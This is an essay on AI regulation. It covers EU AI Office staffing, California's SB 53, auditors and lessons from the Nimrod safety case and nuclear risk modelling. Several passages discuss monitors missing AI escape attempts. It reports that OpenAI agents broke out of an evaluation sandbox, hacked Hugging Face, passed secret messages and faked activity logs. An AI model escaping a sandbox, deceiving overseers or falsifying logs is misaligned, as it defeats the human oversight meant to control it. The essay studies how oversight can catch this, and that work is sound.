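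A rough calculation suggests that critique alone would need fewer people. If 10 companies each send two reports a year, the office has 20 to read. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on one safety case, and at that rate 20 reports would need about seven full-time reviewers. But their case covered only scheming, while a model report covers at least four risks. If each risk takes as long, the office needs about 27 reviewers, roughly two thirds of the safety unit. The remaining 13 or so would have to test models, follow up incidents and help build legal cases. The office would need more reviewers if companies had several strong models or updated them often.

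The office could therefore read every report closely or run its own evaluations, but it would struggle to do both. Two experienced people could each spend three days on a first reading of each report and pick out the arguments that deserve months of work. Doing this for all 20 reports would take only about half of one post's time.

The European Commission writes in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it has established the "structures and competencies" it needs. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides support. Since 2025 the office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and it intends to use its formal powers only when the dialogues are not enough.

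The dialogues are a strength because officials can ask the follow-up questions that Barrett and colleagues could not. But the dialogues are private, so outsiders can't tell whether officials found errors in a provider's reasoning or mostly helped it fill in missing sections. The work also requires expertise beyond cybersecurity, because someone has to judge claims about biology, manipulation and a model's hidden goals.

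### One-year contracts and European passports

Dagens PS gives the Commission's rigid pay scales, which compare badly with what AI companies offer, as a main reason for the office's slow recruitment. The office's budget was €46.5 million in 2025, less than half of what AISI started with, according to figures in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two employees left Brussels for AISI that year.

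The terms of the new posts also restrict who can apply and how long they can stay. The initial contract lasts one year and can be extended to six years in total. Applicants must be EU citizens, know a second official language, and pass the EU's standard selection tests, which does not guarantee an offer. The American who leads AISI's red team could not apply without a European passport. Nor could most specialists in London or San Francisco, where much of the relevant experience is. An official who has learned over several years to spot a weak safety case must leave or find another kind of post when the six years are up. HSE's warning about corporate memory applies here.

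The call covers the right kinds of knowledge. The Commission is seeking people who can test models, assess risks, audit a company against the rules, and combine knowledge of AI with a field such as biological weapons or loss of control. But technology specialists are only one of the four groups it is recruiting, alongside lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, and it doesn't say how many it will hire from each. The tasks listed for technology specialists include running evaluations and investigating infringements. Looking for errors in a provider's argument would fit within an investigation, though the call doesn't mention model reports.

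### Experts, contractors and a study of Commitment 8

The office can also draw on outside experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had recently held its first meeting, and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a systemic risk, which may lead to an evaluation under Article 92. Its members could also bring knowledge that the staff lack. For example, a biologist might notice that a company's test of weapons knowledge covers facts that any student could look up.

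To do that, the biologist has to see the test. An expert the Commission appoints for an evaluation can receive confidential material and must protect it. But panel members who give only general advice, such as which risks deserve attention, will not find the faults in a particular report. The Commission has not said publicly how many model reports, if any, the panel's members have read.

Contractors mostly supply new evidence. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and one part of the contract covers evaluating AI agents. The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, so that it need not rely only on what providers tell it, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September. A contractor's test can expose an error, but officials must then judge both the provider's analysis and the contractor's. They need to notice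 if the contractor tested an older version of the model or stopped testing too early.

The test's usefulness depends heavily on what officials ask for. A request to "evaluate the safety of this agent" will probably produce another long report. To write a better brief, officials need to have already critiqued the model report. They can then choose a step in the provider's argument, such as the claim that a monitor misses 2% of escape attempts, and ask the contractor to measure that rate after the sandbox has failed.

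The office also publishes studies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers Commitment 8 of the code, which deals with who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It interprets the commitment, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist for providers. It does not assess any particular provider.

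An official could use the checklist to criticise a framework. The code says, for example, that the executive who supports and monitors risk management should not also run research or product development. Anyone who reads a framework can see if it gives both jobs to the same person, and the study explains why that matters. The study makes this part of a provider's documents easier to critique, but it doesn't help officials judge whether a model can hide its goals or whether a monitor works, which are the questions for which the office most needs its few specialists.

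## California, New York and Illinois, which rely on summaries and outside auditors

American states ask developers for less than the EU does and expect private auditors to do more of the checking. California acted first with SB 53, a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers send summaries of some of their risk assessments to the state, but not the full assessments. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

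### What developers publish and what they send

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, and manages the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight. With each new model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

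Developers also send confidential summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which handles disasters. These summaries cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of a developer's models, and are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. This covers a gap in the EU's rules, which don't require a model report until a model is released. Cal OES should therefore receive some information about an internal model like Anthropic's Model 2.

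The act defines catastrophic risk more precisely than Google DeepMind's safety case defined severe harm. Under the act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The act does not state how likely such an incident may be before the risk is unacceptable.

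### What an official can test in a summary

The hypothetical developer that put the yearly risk of an agent's escape at 1 in 10,000 might write in its summary: "We assessed the risk that an internal agent copies itself outside the company and judged it very low, given our training, sandbox and monitoring." This might well satisfy the act, which doesn't prescribe what a summary must contain.

An official could compare that sentence with other documents. If a company's published framework commits it to assessing four dangers from internal use and the summary covers one, the summary is incomplete. If a company has publicly raised its estimate of a risk from "very low" to "low", as Anthropic did in August, its next summary should reflect the change. The official could also compare summaries from different quarters and ask why the wording changed, or why it stayed the same after a serious incident.

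But the official can't test the reasoning, because the sentence leaves out the three factors and the tests behind them.

Cal OES can ask for this material, but the act does not require developers to supply it. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets and security. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the act gives Cal OES no right to read it. The office must review developers' incident reports, but its only duties for the summaries are to set up a way to receive them and to restrict who sees them.

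Other parts of the act could reveal evidence. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and could obtain records in the lawsuit. But the act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which might cover an honest mistake like Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure. The act also protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents from retaliation if they report violations or serious dangers to the Attorney General. In the invented case, an employee with that job who knew about the forty discarded tests could report the developer if leaving them out made the summary misleading.

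These routes all depend on someone already suspecting a problem. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions for enforcement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

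### Two science advisors

California has begun to bring in people who could question a developer. *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (Friedrich, 2026) announced that Michael Chen had joined Cal OES and Justin Norman had joined the Department of Technology, both in June 2026. The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a non-profit that the Legislature established in 1988, launched the program, which also places CCST's Senior AI Fellows in both agencies.

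Chen came from METR, where he helped review a developer's report on sabotage risk, work that few officials anywhere have done. His duties at Cal OES include advising on critical incidents and on the risks of internal use, such as sabotage by agents and automated research. The confidential summaries cover these internal-use risks. He used to advise leading developers on their risk frameworks, so he may now have to judge documents he helped shape.

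CCST employs the Cal OES advisor and places them there full-time under a memorandum of understanding, according to its job notice, *AI Science Advisor to California Governor’s Office of Emergency Services* (2026). The notice lists a salary of $190,000 to $220,000 and a commitment of at least one year, and names no outside funder. CCST also told applicants they might qualify for an exchange scheme that would let them keep a closer tie to their current institution, though it is not known whether either advisor used the scheme. The Department of Technology post runs from May 2026 to June 2027, and any extension depends on funding, according to a copy of the advertisement, Skoll World Forum's *AI Science Advisor* (2026).

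It is less clear what the advisors may see. SB 53 restricts reports on internal use to "personnel with a specific need to know". Chen's duties give him an obvious need, but the act doesn't settle whether "personnel" includes a non-profit's employee. Norman's claim is weaker because the act gives his department the different job of recommending each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model".

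One person could read everything Cal OES is likely to receive. If five companies each send four summaries a year, an experienced reader who spends three days on each would need 60 days. If the state could demand the full assessments and reviewed each as thoroughly as Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's case, it would need about seven full-time reviewers, more than it has now.

### The Hugging Face breach and the reporting threshold

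In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The act requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident within 15 days. Three require actual harm: death or injury after unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. No such harm is publicly known to have followed the breach.

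The remaining kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" does not count. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the act's wording seems narrower. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, and the agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If they did this to deceive OpenAI, the exclusion might not apply, because the evaluation was not designed to elicit deception.

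Cal OES may still have been right, because someone also has to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and that takes evidence about what the agents did and why. Snow gave the office's view about two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. OpenAI had been in contact with government authorities, so Snow may have known more than the public, but the act gave his office no right to the logs.

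OpenAI let the investigators see only 18 days of events, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded. An official would most need answers to these questions before believing OpenAI's next assessment of internal risk.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases and rules on what data developers must preserve. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In November the Attorney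 General sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents. The lawsuit may produce the records that SB 53 did not, though months after the attacks.

### The Carnegie study and its authors' new jobs

SB 53 is based on "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning. Rules written too early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and the evidence these bodies collect helps legislators write better rules later.

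SB 53 does much more to build trust than to enable verification. It requires companies to disclose their conclusions but mostly lets them decide how much of the evidence to include. Cal OES can't require a developer to show that the conclusion in a summary follows from its tests, although the study says the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recognise that the law is only a first step. They recommend that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also treat some mundane decisions as important, such as how officials sort incoming incident reports and how detailed a framework has to be. If a framework promises only "appropriate testing", officials can't check whether the developer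 has followed it.

Several contributors changed jobs after finishing their work on the study. Chen is at Cal OES, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI. These moves show how few people do this work, though not that anyone softened the advice. A state that wants to hire a specialist has to compete with the companies the specialist would check.

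### Auditors in four jurisdictions

California has twice considered making audits compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits. A later draft of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

The two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes both laws. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law to register with the Government Operations Agency by 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest likely to impair their objectivity. Their reports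 must describe the limits of the audit and whether the company followed its own safety standards. SB 813 also lets auditors who demonstrate expertise in AI risk obtain a voluntary credential as "independent verification organizations".

The developer chooses and pays the auditor and, because the audit is voluntary, can negotiate what the auditor sees. It has a reason to commission an audit, since a court may treat the audit as relevant if someone sues over harm from the model. A company that wants protection in court would prefer an auditor who finds little. Credentialed auditors must report their methods and funding to the agency and the Legislature every year, but officials won't learn from these reports whether a particular audit was any good.

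The agency also has to decide who is expert enough for the credential. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought the deadline for publishing the criteria forward to 1 May 2027. The Department of Technology is part of the agency, so Norman would be a natural choice to help write them. His post ends the following month unless the state finds money to extend it, before the agency has had much chance to apply the criteria.

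In November a group of experts and state agencies recommended going much further. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Officials would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those who lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that auditors would have to give regulators unredacted findings. The recommendations have no legal force unless the Legislature adopts them.

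New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and provides for a state office to supervise developers. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that, when California passed SB 53, the New York bill let officials inspect the redacted parts of safety plans except where federal law protected them. That right would let an official check whether a redaction mattered to the argument, which Cal OES can't do.

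Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. Because the audits are annual, a developer can't skip the next one after a critical report. The requirement does less to protect the auditor's independence if the developer can hire a different auditor the following year. How much Illinois officials learn will depend on whether they receive the full findings and employ anyone who can question those findings.

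The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Trump and six technology companies, also provides for an external auditor. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls and a board committee as well. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it gives officials no power to reject a company's choice of auditor or to demand the auditor's findings. If a federal office did receive an audit, the Commerce Department's small testing centre would be the most likely place to find someone able to judge it.

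### The case for private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for this approach. It proposes that private organisations with deep and secure access to confidential information verify developers' claims about safety and security. Outsiders could then rely on the auditors' conclusions, as investors rely on audited accounts. This would "avoid relying entirely on governments" to have the necessary expertise, capacity and agility.

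They want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its computers and how it makes decisions. They define four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access and depend less on the company's statements. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

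The levels would help an official judge which deceptions an audit could have missed. A finding of no major problem means little if the auditor saw only what the company selected. Auditors would also state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and an audit would lapse when those conditions change.

The table compares this proposal with California's laws and the November recommendations.

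| | California's 2026 laws | November 2026 recommendations | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | No | Yes | Public buyers would require it, and insurance would encourage it |
| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | The developer, or possibly the state | Standard terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer | They urge a search for other ways to pay |
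| What does the auditor see? | Whatever the developer agrees to | Enough to test the models | Model internals, training, records and staff, depending on the level |
| What do officials receive? | Credentialed auditors' yearly reports on methods and funding | Unredacted findings | The full report in some cases |
| Who judges the auditor? | The Government Operations Agency | State licensing officials | An accreditation program and an "auditor of auditors" |

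Private auditors can pay higher salaries than a state, hire foreigners more easily and serve several governments at once. A proper audit also needs experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, according to guidelines that Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology helped write. California is unlikely to employ all these experts. An auditor working for ten companies would see more systems than any state official does, and could recognise a weak monitor by comparing it with the other nine.

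The main weakness is that auditors need repeat business. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Rif Saurous of METR described the same "soft pressure" at a state Senate hearing. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool to fund the evaluators, an idea Anthropic supports.

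O'Shaughnessy expects that companies audited only because the law requires it will do the minimum, making it harder for auditors to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. Developers would find it harder to silence several groups than one, and more than 200 researchers and evaluators have asked them to let several in, with full editorial control and the same access as the companies' own safety staff.

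### Why officials still have to judge the auditors

Better payment rules would reduce bias, but honest auditors also make mistakes. An auditor might check the records and confirm that the invented developer's monitor misses 2% of staged escapes, but the estimate of 1 in 10,000 would still be wrong because the tests took place inside a working sandbox. An official who can't spot this error in the developer's report won't spot it in the auditor's. British officials learned that they couldn't rely on outside reviewers to catch mistakes when consultants approved a flawed safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft.

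California's recommendations would require officials to make decisions that they can't leave to an auditor. To assign auditors, they would have to distinguish firms that are competent to test for sabotage from those that only know office security. To revoke a licence for lack of expertise, they would have to show that the auditor's work was poor. They would also have to settle disagreements between auditors about the same model.

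The proposed shutdown power would be the hardest test of state officials' ability to assess risk. They could halt a model at once on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and the developer could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials might have only hours to decide whether an auditor's warning was sound, and would then have to defend their reasoning against the developer's experts.

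Brundage and colleagues partly accept the objection. Their "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. This would reduce the number of experts the government needs, but whoever approves a standard for testing monitors must still know enough to notice that it omits tests after a breakout.

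A state could judge the auditors by rechecking a sample of their work. Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI takes about half a person-year per claim. At that rate, one full-time specialist could recheck one claim at each of two companies every year. If auditors didn't know in advance which claims the state would choose, they would have a reason to assess every claim carefully. AB 1405 already requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. To recheck claims, the state would also need a clear right to open those files whenever it chose and to question the people who wrote them.

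## The Nimrod aircraft safety case and the consultants who approved it

In 2004 Britain's Ministry of Defence was reviewing a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. The manufacturer had written most of it, and an independent firm advised officials on whether to accept it. American states are now building a similar arrangement for AI developers. The officials and the firm both approved the safety case, although it was plainly unfinished. Two years later, one of the hazards it had left unresolved destroyed a Nimrod.

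Nimrod XV230 was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, he calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

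### A hot duct in a bay where fuel could collect

The Nimrod had a duct that carried hot air from a running engine to one the crew wanted to restart in flight. The duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a compartment called the No. 7 tank dry bay, according to SPE, the petroleum engineers' society. BAE Systems' predecessors fitted the duct in about 1969, when the aircraft was new. They connected an extra cooling unit to it in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989.

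The Review treats all three changes as design flaws that led to the fire. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct system, parts of which reached 400 degrees, ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, though a leaking pipe coupling was also possible. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic fire suppression.

### From the hazard log to the signature

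New regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems had started the Nimrod's safety case in 2001 and carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team, the office that managed the fleet, completed the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The Polish trade publication Altair values the programme at £400,000.

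Engineers use a hazard log to record what could go wrong with a system, how likely and severe they judge each hazard to be, and what keeps it under control. BAE Systems left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards "Open", or unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, because the hot duct, Hazard H73, was in both, so between 40% and 70% of the hazards were unfinished in at least one of these ways. For many of them, BAE Systems had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

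At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the officials and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

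The officials and QinetiQ could have protected themselves by reading BAE Systems' reports. The project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the work, with too little supervision. It did not read the reports carefully, and it never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, who asked no intelligent questions, and it later signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

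The officials and QinetiQ had relied on the same misleading presentation, so the second signature on BAE Systems' work added almost no assurance, though an outsider would have counted two checks. If the two reviews had been independent and each had a 30% chance of missing a given flaw, both would have missed it only 9% of the time.

The project team then graded the outstanding risks itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Its leader, Baber, later said the team had rated an explosion in the dry bay "improbable", according to Army Technology. He thought it should have had a higher rating, which would have led to further action.

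### What a careful reader could have found

Haddon-Cave blames the officials and QinetiQ for not reading the reports. That criticism makes sense only if a reader could have seen that the work was incomplete. An official with no knowledge of aircraft could have counted the open entries in the hazard log in an hour or so, and their number alone was reason enough to send the document back.

The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay at all. Noticing this omission would have taken some engineering knowledge. A reader who knew that the bay contained both fuel pipes and a very hot duct would have asked what would put out a fire there.

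A reader would have needed maintenance records or a visit to the aircraft to judge whether "improbable" was right. Nimrods had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. In November 2004, before the ministry had finished the safety case, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The Review says this should have been a "wake up call". The aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, knew most about how the planes behaved in service, but they had no part in writing the case and very few knew it existed.

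A competent reader could therefore have rejected the safety case by reading it, but might not have been able to predict the fire. A rejection would at least have forced BAE Systems to assess H73 properly, which it had not done.

### Thirty years of safe flying

Haddon-Cave attributes the carelessness to most people involved assuming that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

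By the rule of three, 30 years without a fire of this kind suggests only that the whole fleet's risk was below about 1 in 10 a year. The permanent refuelling equipment had been in use for only about 15 of those years by 2004, which raises the limit to about 1 in 5. The planes were also getting old, and the RAF had been flying them harder since the late 1990s. A clean record is evidence only about past conditions, and the same is true of the weeks of public use that reassured METR about Claude Opus 4.6.

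The ministry had also become a weaker customer. The Review's chapter on the cuts, reproduced by UKMAMS OBA, lists a 3% budget cut between 2000 and 2003 and a target for the ministry's logistics organisation to save 20% of its output costs by 2005/06. The ministry also went through repeated reorganisations. Haddon-Cave thought the upheaval distracted people from safety and made the project team less able to do its job. He wrote that the team had "outsourced its thinking". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* treats the episode as a good example of a failure to be an intelligent customer, a buyer able to question and reject expert work. It quotes the Review, which described the ministry's monitoring of BAE Systems as the "antonym of intelligent".

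Officials had already heard many of the same complaints about consultants from witnesses at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, as Haddon-Cave pointed out in his speech. A senior railway inspector told that inquiry that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector said that auditors checked paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Haddon-Cave also cites the safety engineer Tim Kelly, who wrote that a safety case needs one person who can develop it and another who can challenge its assumptions, and that the skills to challenge them are too often missing.

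### The companies' replies

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised unreservedly and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures. Haddon-Cave had described its conduct more harshly, accusing it of deliberately withholding the number of open hazards. BAE Systems (2009) also said it had already applied the lessons of its mistakes, which a military board of inquiry had first identified in 2007.

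BAE Systems added by email that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so nobody can prove where the fuel came from. That uncertainty does little to excuse the safety case, because BAE Systems should have assessed the hot duct whatever the fuel's source. QinetiQ said it wanted time to study the report before replying in detail and would seek to learn from it.

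### Risk cases and a new aviation authority

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but stop buying them from industry. The regulator and the armed services would write and maintain them, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one short, easily understood document, backed by a single register of risks. He wanted to call it a "Risk Case", because the name "safety case" encouraged authors to assume safety. He said consultants had padded the existing safety cases to justify their invoices, and audits had looked at the process more than the substance.

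Bringing the work in-house would not have been enough to save XV230, since the ministry's own officials graded H73 as tolerable. A regulator that owns a risk case may also be judging its own work. AI regulators can't directly bring the work in-house, because the developer owns the model and knows how it was built. They can still insist that a government employee read the whole safety case and have the authority to reject it.

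The Review also called for an independent authority to control military airworthiness. In December 2009 the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs how the government would implement the recommendations. He concentrated on the creation of a military aviation authority, changes to airworthiness management, and the ministry's relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009).

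The Military Aviation Authority now sets the rules for these documents, which it still calls safety cases. Its manual on them, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod case and Kelly's list of traps. ONR, the nuclear regulator, also has a guide for its inspectors with one appendix on common problems with safety cases and another on the shortcomings that Haddon-Cave found.

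These manuals show that regulators now teach their staff what went wrong. They are weak evidence that officials have become better at questioning a safety case, because an inspector can know the pitfalls and still miss one in a long technical document. Comparing officials' objections to later safety cases with the faults discovered afterwards would provide stronger evidence.

### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

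Some critics think the safety case format itself misleads even good readers. Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to notice evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the main published criticisms of the method and attributes the criticism to Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

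Leveson (2016), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, points to major differences in how certifiers decide whether a risk is acceptable and what evidence they require. In a discussion among safety engineers (System Safety Mailing List, *NYTimes*, 2014), Andrew Rae paraphrased another of her concerns, that a safety case leads the regulator to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when the regulator should be acting as their adversary.

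Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. It says the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor. Haddon-Cave blamed the way the ministry used safety cases, but he recommended keeping them and, in his speech, called them "invaluable" when used properly.

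The Nimrod example supports Leveson's argument about authors better than her argument about regulators. The people who wrote the safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and they missed the main danger. Haddon-Cave saw a similar risk in goal-structured notation, a way of drawing a safety case as a tree of claims. The top claim is that the system is safe, so the diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. QinetiQ hadn't read the reports at all, which is a more basic failure than reading them with bias.

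Defenders of the method have several replies. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked why the engineers who approve designs in civil aerospace don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, on the System Safety Mailing List, wrote that assessors work the same way under both systems, that some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment to both, and that he saw no sign of a systematic bias. These replies are based on experience in the field, not on a count of the errors that assessors missed under each system.

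Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Their point about timing doesn't apply to the Nimrod, whose safety case came more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service, or to AI safety cases that rely mostly on tests at the point of release. In both situations, the safety case's author is writing about a finished product that an organisation wants to use.

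One way to counter the bias is to have someone argue the opposite, as Barrett and colleagues did with their counter-cases and as OpenAI's guidelines require with a written dissent. Kelly and John McDermid, his colleague at the University of York, suggested changing the main claim too, so that a safety case argues that "the risks are controlled" and identifies where they still need work. BAE Systems would then have had to point out the Nimrod's open hazards in its own argument, where even a hurried official might have seen them.

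## The US nuclear regulator and its own risk models

The officials who accepted the Nimrod safety case had no analysis of their own to compare it with. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, has its own risk model of each plant, so when an operator reports how dangerous an incident was, NRC staff can calculate the figure themselves. The agency developed this ability after outside experts criticized in detail a risk estimate that the government had commissioned.

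### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was and how much harm it would do, according to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and some of its officials hoped to prove that reactors were safe, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledges in its history of the project. The work took three years and cost $3 million. The NRC took over reactor regulation in January 1975 and published the result that October as the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400.

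No commercial reactor had melted down, so Rasmussen's team could not estimate the risk by counting past meltdowns. They calculated it from the failures of individual parts, using event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a mishap and follows it forward, branching at each safeguard depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safeguard and works backward to the smaller failures that could cause it. An "and" gate in a fault tree means that all the smaller failures must happen, and an "or" gate means that any one is enough.

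Here is a small example with invented numbers. A plant loses outside electricity once every ten years on average. The event tree then asks whether the backup generators work and, if they don't, whether staff restore power before the core overheats. Staff fail to do so one time in ten. The plant has two generators, each with a 0.02 chance of failing, so the chance that both fail separately is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. They also share a fuel tank, and the chance that bad fuel stops both is 0.001. Either route is enough, so the fault tree gives about 0.0014 for the loss of all backup power. The risk of core damage is

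0.1 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 0.000014, or about 1 in 71,000 a year.

Without the shared fuel tank, the answer would be 1 in 250,000. Engineers call bad fuel in a shared tank a common cause failure, and an analyst who overlooks it multiplies probabilities as if they were independent. The trees for a real reactor contain billions of possible paths, so analysts also have to choose which to leave out.

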